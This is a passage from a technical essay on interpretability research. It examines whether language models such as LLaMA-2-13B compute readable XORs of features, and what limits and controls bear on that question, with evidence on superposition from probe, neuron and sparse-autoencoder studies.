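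Results on other logical combinations are mixed. Bürger and colleagues found that t_G also separated true from false statements formed with "and" or "or", although the training data contained no such statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that truth probes transfer well across simple logical transformations, but less well to question-answering benchmarks. A commenter on the forum post *How well do truth probes generalise* reported that probes on LLaMA-2-70B often transfer to negated statements, so probes do not always fail on negation.

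The counting tasks in the study by Poulis and colleagues come closest to the contrast between AND and XOR. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" is true only when both cities are in France, so it is an AND. When the list has five cities, a weighted sum of the five facts can't be high at a count of two and low at both one and three, so the answer needs a further nonlinear step, as XOR does. The truth of the two-city statements could be read from the model's activations in early to middle layers, but that of the five-city statements only in late layers. One would expect this order if the two-city answer is readable without dedicated computation and the model has to compute the five-city answer. But the five-city statements also require more facts, so the difference may reflect their length.

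None of these later studies tested pairs as unrelated as has_alice and has_not, and there seems to be no systematic test of such pairs on a model newer than LLaMA-2. Little more is therefore known about the 2024 result for unrelated features than when Marks and the commenters discussed it, though the case of truth and negation now has a fairly detailed explanation.

### How many XORs could a model hold?

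The second puzzle Marks raised is that the number of functions a model represents would grow exponentially with the number of features. If a model represents the XOR of any two features, it should also represent the XOR of that result with a third feature, and so on. Three features give seven functions: the features themselves, three pairwise XORs and one XOR of all three. N features give 2ᴺ − 1, which is about a million for N = 20. Shah replied that the pattern may stop at pairs, which would leave roughly N² functions. Marks answered that the model would then need some way to distinguish its original features from the XORs it had already computed.

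The variance-counting limit from the first section applies to both versions. If the features are independent and each is true half the time, all of these XORs are uncorrelated, so the R² values of their linear readouts from 5,120 dimensions can sum to at most 5,120. Thirteen features have 8,191 XORs of all orders, counting the features themselves. If only pairwise XORs are included, 101 features are enough to exceed the limit, because the features and their XORs make 5,151 functions.

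The number of functions would have to go far past the limit for the effect to be noticeable. With bell-shaped errors, a probe that is right 99 percent of the time on a balanced function has an R² of about 0.84, so 5,120 dimensions can support at most about 6,000 such functions. With 200 features there are 19,900 pairwise XORs, so the average R² could be at most about 0.25, which corresponds to about 72 percent accuracy. No model of this size can make all pairwise XORs of several hundred independent, balanced features readable at once, however it computes them.

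Marks's experiments fell far short of these numbers. Three features give seven functions, and a model with 5,120 dimensions could give each of them its own dimension. The residual stream also combines the output of every earlier layer, including attention, so the probes cannot show which part of the model computed an XOR, or whether the neurons involved also computed other things. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that evidence that one feature is linearly represented does not show that another is. Likewise, evidence that a few XORs are linearly represented does not show that arbitrary ones are.

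A larger test would be hard to design because most features in ordinary text are rare, and the XOR of two rare features is almost the same as their OR. If each is true on 1 percent of inputs and they are independent, a probe for the OR is right about the XOR 99.99 percent of the time. The experimenter therefore has to make the four combinations equally common, as Marks did. But if each pair is balanced in its own set of prompts, every XOR is scored on different inputs and the variance limit no longer applies, just as reweighting the loss removed it in the pairwise-AND task. Comparing the number of readable XORs with the number of dimensions would require a single set of inputs in which a hundred or more features vary independently, with every pairwise XOR probed on all of those inputs.

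## Could XORs be readable without the model having computed them for a purpose?

Yes, a network trained to output only ANDs also makes XORs readable, and in theory so does a wide enough layer of random weights. The cause is less clear in LLaMA-2-13B, where Marks read the XOR of has_alice and has_not almost perfectly. Neither a faulty probe nor random weights alone explains that result well. The remaining possibilities are that the XOR is a side effect of useful computation, or that the model computes many combinations of features in advance. No published experiment distinguishes between these two explanations.

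### Artefacts of the probe

Marks's probes could overfit because they had fewer training examples than dimensions, but overfitting lowers accuracy on held-out statements. Suppose the XOR shifts the activations by two standard deviations of the noise, in either direction from the average, and the noise is equal in all directions. The ideal probe would be 98 percent accurate, but a probe that takes the difference between the two class averages, estimated from 2,400 examples, would reach only about 95 percent. The separation in LLaMA-2-13B must therefore be fairly large.

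The split between training and test statements is a more serious concern. Marks acknowledged that the two sets were not independent, and each statement in the data has a negated partner with the same city, country and name in front. If one partner is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe can score well or badly on the test statement because it memorized the partner.

For has_alice XOR has_not, a probe that memorized the city from one partner would get the other wrong, because both partners have the same name and only one contains "not", so their labels are always opposite. For has_not XOR label, memorizing the city helps, because the XOR is "yes" in both versions whenever the city is in the named country. The flaw could therefore have inflated the score for has_not XOR label, but not the score for has_alice XOR has_not, which is the one that matters here.

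Researchers who study probes measure this kind of memorisation with control tasks, which give each word type a random label, so that a probe that does well has learned the identities of the words (*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, 2026). For the cities data, one could give each city a random label, train a probe on the affirmative statements and test it on the negated ones. Marks did not report such a control.

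A probe can also succeed by reading something correlated with its target. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may instead be reading which word is present. It also points out that scores for different features are not directly comparable, since a high score shows only that the information is available. Probes for has_alice and for its XOR with has_not may both have near-perfect accuracy but read signals of very different size.

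### Random weights

Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer of ReLU neurons with no bias and random weights, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, makes every pairwise AND readable when at most s inputs are on. With all but negligible probability, the error on every such combination of inputs shrinks like 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

The readout for a pair adds the neurons whose two weights on that pair have the same sign and subtracts the others. When only the two inputs of the pair are on, a neuron with matching signs outputs 0.80 on average, in units of the typical weight, and a neuron with opposite signs outputs 0.33, because weights of opposite sign partly cancel. Scaling the difference gives a readout of 1. When only one of the two inputs is on, the sign of the other weight doesn't affect the output, so the two groups cancel on average.

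When one input of the pair and one unrelated input are on, the leftover error is about 4.3/√d, or 0.14 for 1,000 neurons and 0.04 for 10,000. The error grows roughly in proportion to s, the number of inputs that are on, which matches the s²/d variance of the dense circuit that Newgas found.

XOR follows directly, because

v₁ XOR v₂ = v₁ + v₂ − 2(v₁ AND v₂).

If a probe can read each input and the AND within an error of ε, it can read the XOR within 4ε. Hänni and colleagues show that, for a fixed sparsity s, d neurons reading a d-dimensional vector can make all pairwise ANDs readable even when the inputs are in superposition, for a number of features as large as any fixed power of d. They suggest that this could explain Marks's findings. They also warn that a successful probe, or a direction that explains, say, 80 percent of a concept's variance, may not be strong evidence that the model uses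 the concept.

To test whether the XOR appears by chance, Marks shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in LLaMA-2-13B along the last dimension. This erases what the model learned but keeps the basic statistics of its weights. Probes could still read has_alice and has_not, since a word's embedding is the same each time the word occurs, but the probe for their XOR did no better than the 75 percent accuracy available from an OR. Marks concluded that random mixing did not explain the XOR.

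A commenter then tried a simpler setting, passing vectors of +1s and −1s through ten random ReLU layers with skip connections (each layer's output is added to its input). The XOR of two entries was not readable from the result, but it became readable when the input consisted of many copies of a shorter vector. The commenter thought that such redundancy was common in transformers, though perhaps not to the extent needed.

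The variance-counting limit gives a simple reason for this difference. If the input has d independent entries and the skip connections keep all of them readable, this takes all d dimensions and leaves none for XORs. An input that repeats n distinct entries takes only n dimensions.

The shuffled model is a weaker control than it looks, because shuffling also destroys the learned attention that carries the name and the word "not" to the final full stop. Both features may be weak when they arrive, which weakens their nonlinear mixture even more. In a ReLU layer without bias, unrelated inputs might give each neuron's sum a standard deviation of σ. If the second feature moves that sum up or down by σ/10, the part of the output that depends on both features together is only about 8 percent as large as the part that depends on the first feature alone. A probe could then read each feature easily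 but fail to detect the XOR. Training might strengthen the features enough to make the same accidental mixing detectable.

### Reading an XOR from a network trained on ANDs

The network that Newgas trained on all pairwise ANDs provides a cleaner example, because its loss never rewarded an XOR. For any pair of inputs, its neurons fall into four classes according to whether each weight is high or low, and an AND is a weighted sum of the four class averages. A different weighted sum gives the XOR:

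v₁ XOR v₂ ≈ (20/3)(B1 + B2) − (40/3)C.

When both inputs are off, every class averages 0.05, so the terms cancel. When one input is on, one of the B classes averages 0.15 and the other classes in the formula are zero, so the result is 1. When both are on, B1, B2 and C are all zero, so the result is 0.

Newgas also prints a readout for the single input v₁, which is 4A − 4B1 + (8/3)B2 − (8/3)C. On the paper's own truth table this returns v₂. With only v₁ on, A and B1 both average 0.15, and the formula gives 0. Exchanging B1 and B2 corrects it:

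v₁ ≈ 4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C.

The slip does not affect the size of the weights, which the paper's argument depends on. The table gives the weight on each neuron when the layer has 1,000 neurons.

| Class | Neurons | Weight per neuron for v₁ | Weight per neuron for the XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 562 | 0.007 | 0 |
| B1 | 188 | 0.014 | 0.036 |
| B2 | 188 | −0.021 | 0.036 |
| C | 62 | −0.043 | −0.213 |
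| Sum of squared weights | | 0.27 | 3.32 |

The XOR readout depends heavily on the small class C, so its squared weights add up to about 12 times those of the other readout. Adding a free constant to both readouts reduces the ratio to about 6.5. Under a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, the ratio is only 2, and Newgas notes that the XOR readout may have the smaller sum for some values of p, the share of high weights.

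As described in the previous section, a probe trained while v₂ is always off learns a mixture of v₁ and the XOR, and a penalty on large weights shifts the mixture towards v₁.

One can work out the mixture exactly if no other inputs are on. The probe with the smallest weights gives each neuron a weight proportional to the change in its output when v₁ comes on. That change is +0.10 for classes A and B1 and −0.05 for B2 and C. On all four inputs, the probe's output is

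0.93 v₁ + 0.07 (v₁ XOR v₂) + 0.41 v₂ + a constant.

The mixture is 93 to 7, far from the even one that worried Marks, and the v₂ term only shifts the threshold.

The XOR readout is also noisier than the AND readout it comes from. With three inputs on, as in training, and the readout scaled so that a true XOR gives 1, the typical error on pairs with both inputs off is about 0.24, twice that of the AND readout. A threshold of 0.5 would misclassify about 2 percent of those pairs as true XORs. That is roughly 85 false positives per input vector, compared with 291 pairs whose XOR is true.

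Training on ANDs thus also makes XORs readable, though less well. For a language model, the corresponding question is what useful computation might have made has_alice XOR has_not readable as a by-product.

### Interference between useful features

One commenter on Marks's results suggested that the model writes each feature slightly differently depending on whether the other is present, without ever computing the XOR as such. A probe can read the XOR if this difference is consistent.

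For example, an attention head uses a softmax to divide a total weight of 1 among the earlier tokens. Suppose that, after exponentiation, the name's score is 1, the score of "not" is 1, and the other tokens' scores add up to 2. The name then gets a third of the attention in statements without "not" and a quarter in statements with it. As a result, the difference the head writes between "Alice" and "Bob" is a quarter smaller in negated statements.

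If "not" only shortens the name's vector, the XOR is still not readable. The four combinations form a trapezoid in a plane, and because its diagonals cross, no straight line separates the two XOR cases from the other two. Part of the change has to point out of the plane. A second head is enough if it also reads the name, ignores "not" and writes in a different direction. The total vector for the name then changes direction when "not" is present, so the four points no longer lie in one plane. This happens more easily in an MLP layer, because different neurons cross their thresholds at different points.

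Marks tentatively favoured a related explanation. Suppose a is "the first name is Michael" and b is "the last name is Jordan". Computing f, "the person is Michael Jordan", is useful to a model, and a probe can then read the XOR of a and b as a + b − 2f. Combining "Alice" with "not" has no such use. But the model may compute many useful features that each happen to correlate slightly with the XOR of those two, and a probe could add them up. Suppose 400 features each shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation, up when the XOR is true and down when it is false, with independent noise. Their sum would shift by two standard deviations in either direction, enough for 98 percent accuracy. Marks thought it would be surprising for so many features to have the right correlations, or for a few to have them with very little noise.

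Both explanations are consistent with the shuffled-weights test, since a shuffled model has no useful features to interfere with each other. They also explain why the XOR is less prominent than the features themselves. In the ReLU calculation above, the interaction was 8 percent of the main effect, and each further feature would shrink it by roughly the same factor, leaving three-way XORs below 1 percent. Shah had postulated such a decay to explain why the pattern might stop at pairs. With the decay, the model does not need to keep track of which features are basic. Marks had considered the possibility that it does keep track, but found it too neat.

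There is little direct evidence. The commenter who proposed interference predicted that probes would score above 50 percent on XORs even in small models, but a probe for OR already scores 75 percent on XOR, so a score above 50 wouldn't be enough to show interference. The same commenter also proposed a better test, which was to train a small network on a task with distinct features and no reason to combine them, and check whether XORs are readable and become more readable as the network has to learn more features. The networks that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained to compute the ReLU of 100 separate inputs would suit this test, because the inputs share neurons and the loss doesn't depend on combinations of them. Newgas's network wouldn't, because its task requires the ANDs.

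### Combinations computed in advance

A transformer's early layers have no information about which combinations of features the later layers will need. Another commenter compared this to reservoir computing, a technique in which a fixed random network produces many nonlinear combinations of its input and only a simple readout is trained. On this view, early layers compute a large assortment of combinations, and later layers use the ones that suit the prompt. The XORs would then serve a purpose as a group, even if a particular one, such as has_alice XOR has_not, is never needed.

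A third commenter guessed that models combine only their most prominent features, which would keep the number of combinations manageable. Fifty such features would have 1,225 pairwise XORs, well below the 5,120 dimensions of LLaMA-2-13B. On Amazon reviews, a probe could not clearly read the XOR of a name and the sentiment. That result fits the guess if the sentiment of a long review is less prominent than a single word, but it fits interference equally well.

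Marks objected that the XORs in the experiments were already useless, so usefulness cannot explain why the model would stop at pairs. Shah answered that computing larger combinations is less likely to be useful, and that training gives fewer resources to less useful features.

The commenter who drew the comparison with reservoir computing made several testable predictions. XORs without a clear use should disappear when a model's loss becomes very low, when its training favours sparsity, or when a smaller model learns to imitate it. Removing them should make the model worse at learning from examples in the prompt. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions. The only relevant observation across layers comes from Pythia-70m, where a probe exceeded 75 percent accuracy only at the last layer. This fits poorly with XORs being computed early and used later, but it comes from a brief comment about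 one small model.

### What the variance limit allows

Whichever explanation is right, a layer's size limits how readable XORs can be on average. With 100 independent features, each true half the time, there are 4,950 pairwise XORs, all uncorrelated with one another. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, their R² values can sum to at most 1,000, so their mean is at most about 0.20. If the layer must also keep the 100 features themselves readable, the mean is at most 0.18. With bell-shaped errors, an R² of 0.20 corresponds to an accuracy of about 69 percent, below the 75 percent of an OR probe, so a test based on accuracy would hardly detect it.

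A random layer already comes close to this limit. About 100 of its 1,000 dimensions go to the features themselves. The other 900 or so consist mostly of products of two features, because the curved part of a ReLU's average response is close to a parabola. A rough calculation for random weights and unlimited probe data gives a mean R² of about 0.15. (The sign-based readout in the theorem does much worse here, because half of the inputs are on at once and it does not cancel their linear effects.) Training therefore has little room to raise the average, but it could still make a few XORs very accurate while making the others less accurate.

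Counting weakly readable XORs cannot distinguish a trained layer from a random one. Knowing which XORs are readable would be more informative. If training made some XORs much more readable than they are in a random layer, and those were the useful ones, this would be evidence that the model computes them for a purpose. If all XORs were about equally readable, this would suggest accidental mixing.

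The calculation holds only for balanced features. With 3 of 100 inputs on, as in Newgas's training data, v₁ + v₂ explains about 96 percent of the variance of v₁ XOR v₂, because the two inputs are rarely on together. A layer that only copied its 100 inputs would then give all 4,950 XORs a high R². This does not violate the limit, because the limit assumes uncorrelated outputs and XORs of rare inputs overlap heavily. R² on sparse inputs is therefore useless as evidence that a network computes XORs.

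Marks's three features are far too few to test this budget. The LLaMA-2-13B result shows a consistent interaction between two unrelated features, but not computation in superposition. Shi and colleagues likewise place a successful probe near the lower end of their scale of claims about a feature and require an intervention for claims near the upper end.

### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists had already found readable XORs in recordings from animals. In their terms, a neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to several aspects of a task, and the mixing is nonlinear if its response to a combination differs from the sum of its responses to the parts. Nonlinear mixing is the condition for a nonzero interaction vector t_ab, which usually makes the XOR readable. Hänni and colleagues cite this literature when they introduce neurons that respond to unrelated inputs.

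Rigotti and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two objects and their order. They estimated the dimensionality of the activity from the number of ways a linear decoder could split the task's conditions into two groups. The dimensionality was high, and it fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes.

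High dimensionality in this sense differs from superposition. The average responses to 24 conditions span at most 23 dimensions around their common mean. If they span all 23, a linear decoder can read all 2²⁴ (nearly 17 million) ways of giving each condition one of two labels. At most 23 of these functions can be uncorrelated, and a few hundred neurons are plenty to represent 23 functions without making them share neurons. A readable XOR therefore suggests that activity spreads over many dimensions relative to the number of conditions, whereas superposition requires more features than dimensions.

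Neuroscience has similar explanations for readable XORs. A population with readable XORs lets a downstream neuron learn any division of the conditions by adjusting only its own input weights, which is Shah's argument for why a language model would have them. Random connections can also produce such a population. *The sparseness of mixed selectivity neurons controls the generalization–discrimination trade-off* (Barak, Rigotti and Fusi, 2013) models a layer of randomly connected neurons, in which stronger nonlinear mixing makes it easier to tell conditions apart but harder to generalise from one to another.

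Language models face the same trade-off when a long XOR vector makes a probe transfer poorly. Later, in neuroscience, Bernardi and colleagues (2020) measured both sides of it in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*. Their task had eight conditions, which can be divided into two equal halves in 35 ways. They tested how many of these divisions a linear decoder could read, and whether a decoder trained on some conditions worked on the others. Both measures were high in the recorded areas, as one would expect if the interaction terms are consistent but shorter than the main terms.

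Rigotti and colleagues found that dimensionality dropped on error trials. This link to behaviour is only a correlation, but the language-model experiments lack such a link. Marks's experiments did not compare XOR readability with whether the model completed a statement correctly.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

The table lists the result that each explanation predicts for four experiments. The entries follow from the mechanisms above, and most are untested.

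| Experiment | Probe artefact | Random mixing | Interference | Computed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on new names, wordings and cities | XOR score falls | Score holds | Score holds | Score holds |
| Replace one MLP layer's weights with random ones and probe that layer's output | No clear prediction | XOR as readable as before | XOR weaker | XOR mostly gone |
| Compare many pairs of features on the same inputs | No better than random labels | Readability follows the strength of the two features | Highest for pairs that share heads or neurons | Highest for pairs that are often useful together |
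| Remove the XOR component from the activations | Output barely changes | Output barely changes | Output barely changes | Output changes on prompts that need the XOR |

The second experiment improves on the shuffled model because it keeps the trained attention that carries both features to the probed position. The new layer should have the same average weight size as the old one. The probe should read only the new layer's output, because the residual stream could already contain an XOR written by an earlier layer.

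Comparing many feature pairs requires measuring the size of each XOR's contribution to the activations, as well as how accurately a probe can read the XOR. *Beyond Decodability* proposes an encoding probe, which reconstructs activations from features. Applied here, it would estimate how much of the activations the XOR term explains after accounting for the two single features. Unlike probe accuracy, this estimate is comparable across pairs.

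For the last experiment, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* describes a method by Elazar and colleagues, who find a feature's direction with a linear probe, remove it, and measure how far the model's performance drops. Removing an XOR direction would also disturb any other feature that overlaps with it, so the drop should be compared with the drop from removing other directions that carry as much variance. Even if the effect were clear, later layers could have learned to use an XOR that first arose by accident, and only checkpoints from training could show whether the XOR became readable before anything depended on it.

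## What do the neurons of real language models show?

Neurons in language models often respond to many unrelated things, and in early layers small groups of neurons together detect a single phrase, much as codewords do in toy networks. But no published experiment seems to have shown such a layer evaluating more functions than it has neurons. Recent work has found that a few hundred neurons can account for some behaviours of a model with 8 billion parameters, so individual neurons may be workable units for studying common functions.

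### Phrases in early layers

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched the MLP layers of seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that predict particular features. They tested more than 100 features using sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to k neurons. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are right) with recall (the share of true cases found) and equals 1 for a perfect probe.

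Averaged over models and features, the best single neuron scored 0.83 and the best eight neurons about 0.90. Eight neurons chosen at random scored 0.755, so a fairly high score alone doesn't show that the selected neurons have a special role.

The strongest evidence of sharing concerns 21 compound words, such as "social security", that mean something different from their parts. Detecting "social security" requires an AND, because the previous token must be "social" and the current token must be "security". For each compound, the probes had to distinguish 2,000 texts ending in the whole phrase from 8,000 texts whose last two words matched the phrase in only one position. Many single neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly. But on ordinary text, the same neurons responded to a wide variety of unrelated phrases.

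These two findings are compatible because the phrase made up a fifth of the probe's examples but is very rare in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron responds to 99 percent of the phrase's occurrences and to 1 percent of everything else. In the probe's dataset, 96 percent of its responses would be to the phrase. In ordinary text, if the phrase ends at one token in 100,000, only about 0.1 percent would be.

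Combining neurons largely solves this problem. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security" and to many other phrases. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed. If each neuron responded to 2 percent of other phrases, independently of the other two, all three would respond together to only 8 phrases in a million. Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of neurons in superposition in a real language model.

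The study tested only 21 phrases, while a layer of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model has 8,192 neurons, so the claim that functions outnumber neurons rests on an argument about scale. Gurnee and colleagues argue that GPT-3 probably recognises more people's names than it has neurons (roughly 5 million), and that it must combine several tokens to recognise each one. This argument is plausible but indirect. The two-neuron athlete network accepts any number of correct names without a separate function for each, although a model that recalls different facts about each person must do more than that.

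The probes also do not show that the neurons computed the phrase. A weighted sum of a layer's inputs can already separate an AND from its parts with a threshold, so the natural comparison is a probe on the layer's input. The choice of plot also matters, because Gurnee and colleagues trained their probes on activations after the nonlinearity but often plotted single neurons before it, where a sum over three neurons is still a weighted sum of the layer's normalised input.

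The last gap is that Gurnee and colleagues compared their chosen neurons with random neurons, and random mixtures of neurons, from the trained model, but not with neurons from an untrained network. By a rough calculation, a few neurons chosen from an untrained layer could also detect "social security" fairly well. Suppose the layer has 8,192 neurons with random weights, and each neuron's sum has three independent, normally distributed parts of equal size: one for the previous word, one for the current word and one for the rest of the text. The neuron with the largest combined weight on "social" and "security" then separates the phrase from partial matches with about 13 percent errors, and the sum of the best three neurons does so with about 3 percent. The trained neurons appear to do better, but the experiment does not measure how much of their performance comes from searching a large layer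 for the best few.

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for traces of superposition in the weights. They show how to place n features that never occur together at equal distances around a circle, so that n ReLU units can recover each one exactly from two dimensions. The weights must grow quickly with n. For 5 features, each unit needs an input weight vector of length 1.2 and a bias of −0.45, while for 100 features it needs 22.5 and −506. Large weights with very negative biases could be a sign of superposition, and this pattern was far more common in the first quarter of the Pythia models' layers than in the rest. But the construction only shows how to recover stored features, and they acknowledge that other causes could produce the same weights.

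In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) use a different measure, based on how activity is spread over the latents of a sparse autoencoder, to estimate how many features a layer uses. In Pythia-70M, the estimated number of features per neuron peaked in the same early MLP layers and then declined. Any problems with using latents to count features also affect this estimate.

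### Dedicated neurons in middle layers

In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to serve a single function. These "context neurons" respond to nearly every token in one kind of text, such as French, code in the Go programming language or patent documents. One neuron responded to the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that word.

One test of whether a model uses these neurons is to set one neuron's activation to zero throughout a text. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing a French neuron this way raised the average loss on French text by 8 percent and left other text almost unaffected. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 percent. The smaller effect is unsurprising, since the small model has about 12,000 neurons and the large one 524,000.

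Gurnee and colleagues stress that they cannot prove that a neuron has only one meaning, because it might also respond to something too rare to appear in their samples. One neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95, but fewer than half of its activations were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles.

The contrast between phrases and contexts fits the toy models, in which important features tended to get their own dimensions and rare ones tended to share. It also fits how often the features occur together. Only one sequence of n tokens can end at any position, so two different phrases of the same length never need the same neurons at once. A context lasts for a whole document and occurs together with many other features, so interference would do more harm.

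### A dictionary for 512 neurons

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, looked for combinations of neurons without naming features in advance. They studied a transformer with a single block, whose MLP layer has 512 ReLU neurons. One of these neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

They trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the layer's activations. Each latent in an autoencoder has its own direction over the 512 neurons, and training rewards accurate reconstruction and low total latent activity. The autoencoders ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents (256 per neuron), and most of the detailed analysis used one with 4,096.

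Bricken and colleagues argue that the latents are better units of analysis than the neurons. They argue that a typical latent is interpretable, that the dictionary accounts for a non-trivial part of what the layer does, and that several latents have specific causal roles but don't correspond to any single neuron. One would expect this if the layer used codewords.

The study supports shared computation only indirectly. A latent for a feature doesn't show that the neurons computed that feature, because the layer may have received it from the attention heads or the token embedding and passed it on. The experimenter also chooses the size of the dictionary, and Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact.

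### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. They compared neurons with dictionary latents as building blocks for circuits, which are small sets of units that are enough to produce a behaviour. The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where, for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars".

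For each of four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each unit contributes to the preference for the right verb. The k units with the largest contributions formed the circuit. They set all other units to their average activation and measured how much of the preference remained on 40 new pairs. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's units to their average activation to see whether the preference disappeared.

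Earlier comparisons used the output of the MLP layer as the neuron baseline, but that output is a shorter vector that already mixes the neurons together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Dictionaries still had an advantage, which disappeared when Arora and colleagues switched to an attribution method called RelP. RelP treats each nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier for the given input, so it needs only one backward pass through the model. With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the preference, and neurons were also competitive with dictionaries in two Gemma 2 models.

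Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position, so Llama 3.1 8B has about 2.3 million units in a five-token prompt. The circuit uses fewer than one in 10,000 of them. This is evidence against a code as dense as the one in Newgas's network, at least for grammatical number.

It is not evidence against sharing, because sparse codewords also give each function only a few neurons. In the network that shared 50 neurons among 100 ReLU functions, the circuit for one function would look small and clean, and one would see the sharing only by comparing the circuits of many functions. Grammatical number is also among the most common and useful features, so it is a likely candidate for dedicated neurons. The phrases for which Gurnee and colleagues found overlap are much rarer.

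The neurons in these circuits often have more than one apparent meaning. In the Llama models, a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which passes through a smooth version of ReLU, so the activation can be clearly positive or negative. One neuron in layer 30 is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. If two meanings never occur together, one neuron can represent both, just as the difference f₁ − f₂ stored two features in one dimension.

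Addition gives further examples. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose contribution to the answer predicts the answer's last digit. They found at least one strong predictor for every digit. The descriptions of these neurons that a language model wrote from other text rarely mention arithmetic.

| Neuron (sign of activation) | Last digit of the sum | AUROC | Automatic description, in brief |
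|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, no. 10677 (−) | 1 | 0.999 | "and" before lists |
| Layer 21, no. 7106 (+) | 6 | 0.981 | "and" in lists or combinations |
| Layer 28, no. 3626 (−) | 3 | 0.952 | Dates |
| Layer 19, no. 12494 (+) | 0 and 1 | 0.906 and 0.869 | Year ranges and similar structure |

The neuron in layer 19 contributes to the answer for two different digits, which never occur in the same sum. The descriptions suggest that the other neurons are also active outside arithmetic, though a poor description could give the same impression. Arora and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues had already found arithmetic neurons of this kind in 2025. The contribution of Arora and colleagues was to show that these neurons affect the answer.

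They also intervened on the neurons. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the method found 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state.

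This is good evidence that the model uses particular neurons, and it contrasts with the 2023 study, where removing individual neurons tied to facts about people had very little effect. But the single-neuron experiment recorded only the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city, so it would not have shown damage to any unrelated functions the neuron may also have.

The circuits are also more complex than the neuron counts suggest. When Arora and colleagues selected connections between neurons as well as the neurons themselves, they needed about 100,000 connections to keep 80 percent of the preference for the right verb. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

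### Other sources of neurons with several meanings

A neuron can respond to unrelated things even if its layer has fewer features than neurons. In the simplest case, the features are at right angles to each other but do not line up with the neurons. This is one reason Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions of features rather than the behaviour of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this misalignment by comparing a layer's 50 best neurons with the 50 best random mixtures of its neurons. The single neurons predicted compound words better, so the features are partly aligned with the neurons. This is evidence against a purely arbitrary rotation, but it does not show that there are more features than neurons.

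Training can also merge features because merging lowers the loss. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that is either on or off and four equally likely features, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for a cross-entropy loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to both A and B, the model has to guess between two tokens whether the neuron is on or off, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

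Under squared error, the two arrangements tie at ½, much as dedicated and shared neurons did in the small networks. But unlike a shared codeword, the merged neuron computes only one function, "A or B", so no readout can recover which of the two was present. Bricken and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This constraint ruled out superposition, but many neurons still had several meanings.

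Neurons can also acquire several meanings by chance. Bereska and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2023) on neurons that do so incidentally, for example through regularisation. If each of 100 features is assigned to one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs of features will share a neuron, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. These pairs remain unless training separates them. Bereska and colleagues also cite evidence that noise during training encourages networks to copy features onto several neurons. One such source of noise is dropout, which switches off random neurons. In their own experiments, dropout lowered the estimated number of features per neuron, so more neurons with several meanings need not mean more superposition.

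Composite features can make several neurons appear to share a function. A probe for "this person is an athlete" may need several neurons because the model has a separate neuron for each sport. Gurnee and colleagues show that co-occurrence can reveal this case, since only one of the sport neurons is active for each athlete. But co-occurrence cannot distinguish a codeword from a composite such as "living female footballer", which a model may represent with one neuron each for living, female and footballer. All three neurons are then active together, as the neurons of a codeword would be.

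Finally, researchers often interpret a neuron from the texts that activate it most, which can be misleading. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an earlier language model, in which these texts made neurons seem to encode one simple concept when they did not. The same happened with linear combinations of neurons, or directions. One reason is that the most extreme examples in a large corpus are often near-copies of one another, so the top texts for almost any direction have something in common.

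A neuron that Gurnee and colleagues studied in the smallest Pythia model illustrates this. In a search over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". The neuron also responds to "prime factors" and many other phrases, but someone who saw only the German examples would take it for a German-word neuron. The illusion can hide a neuron's other meanings as well as suggest meanings it does not have.

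### What a test of shared neurons would have to show

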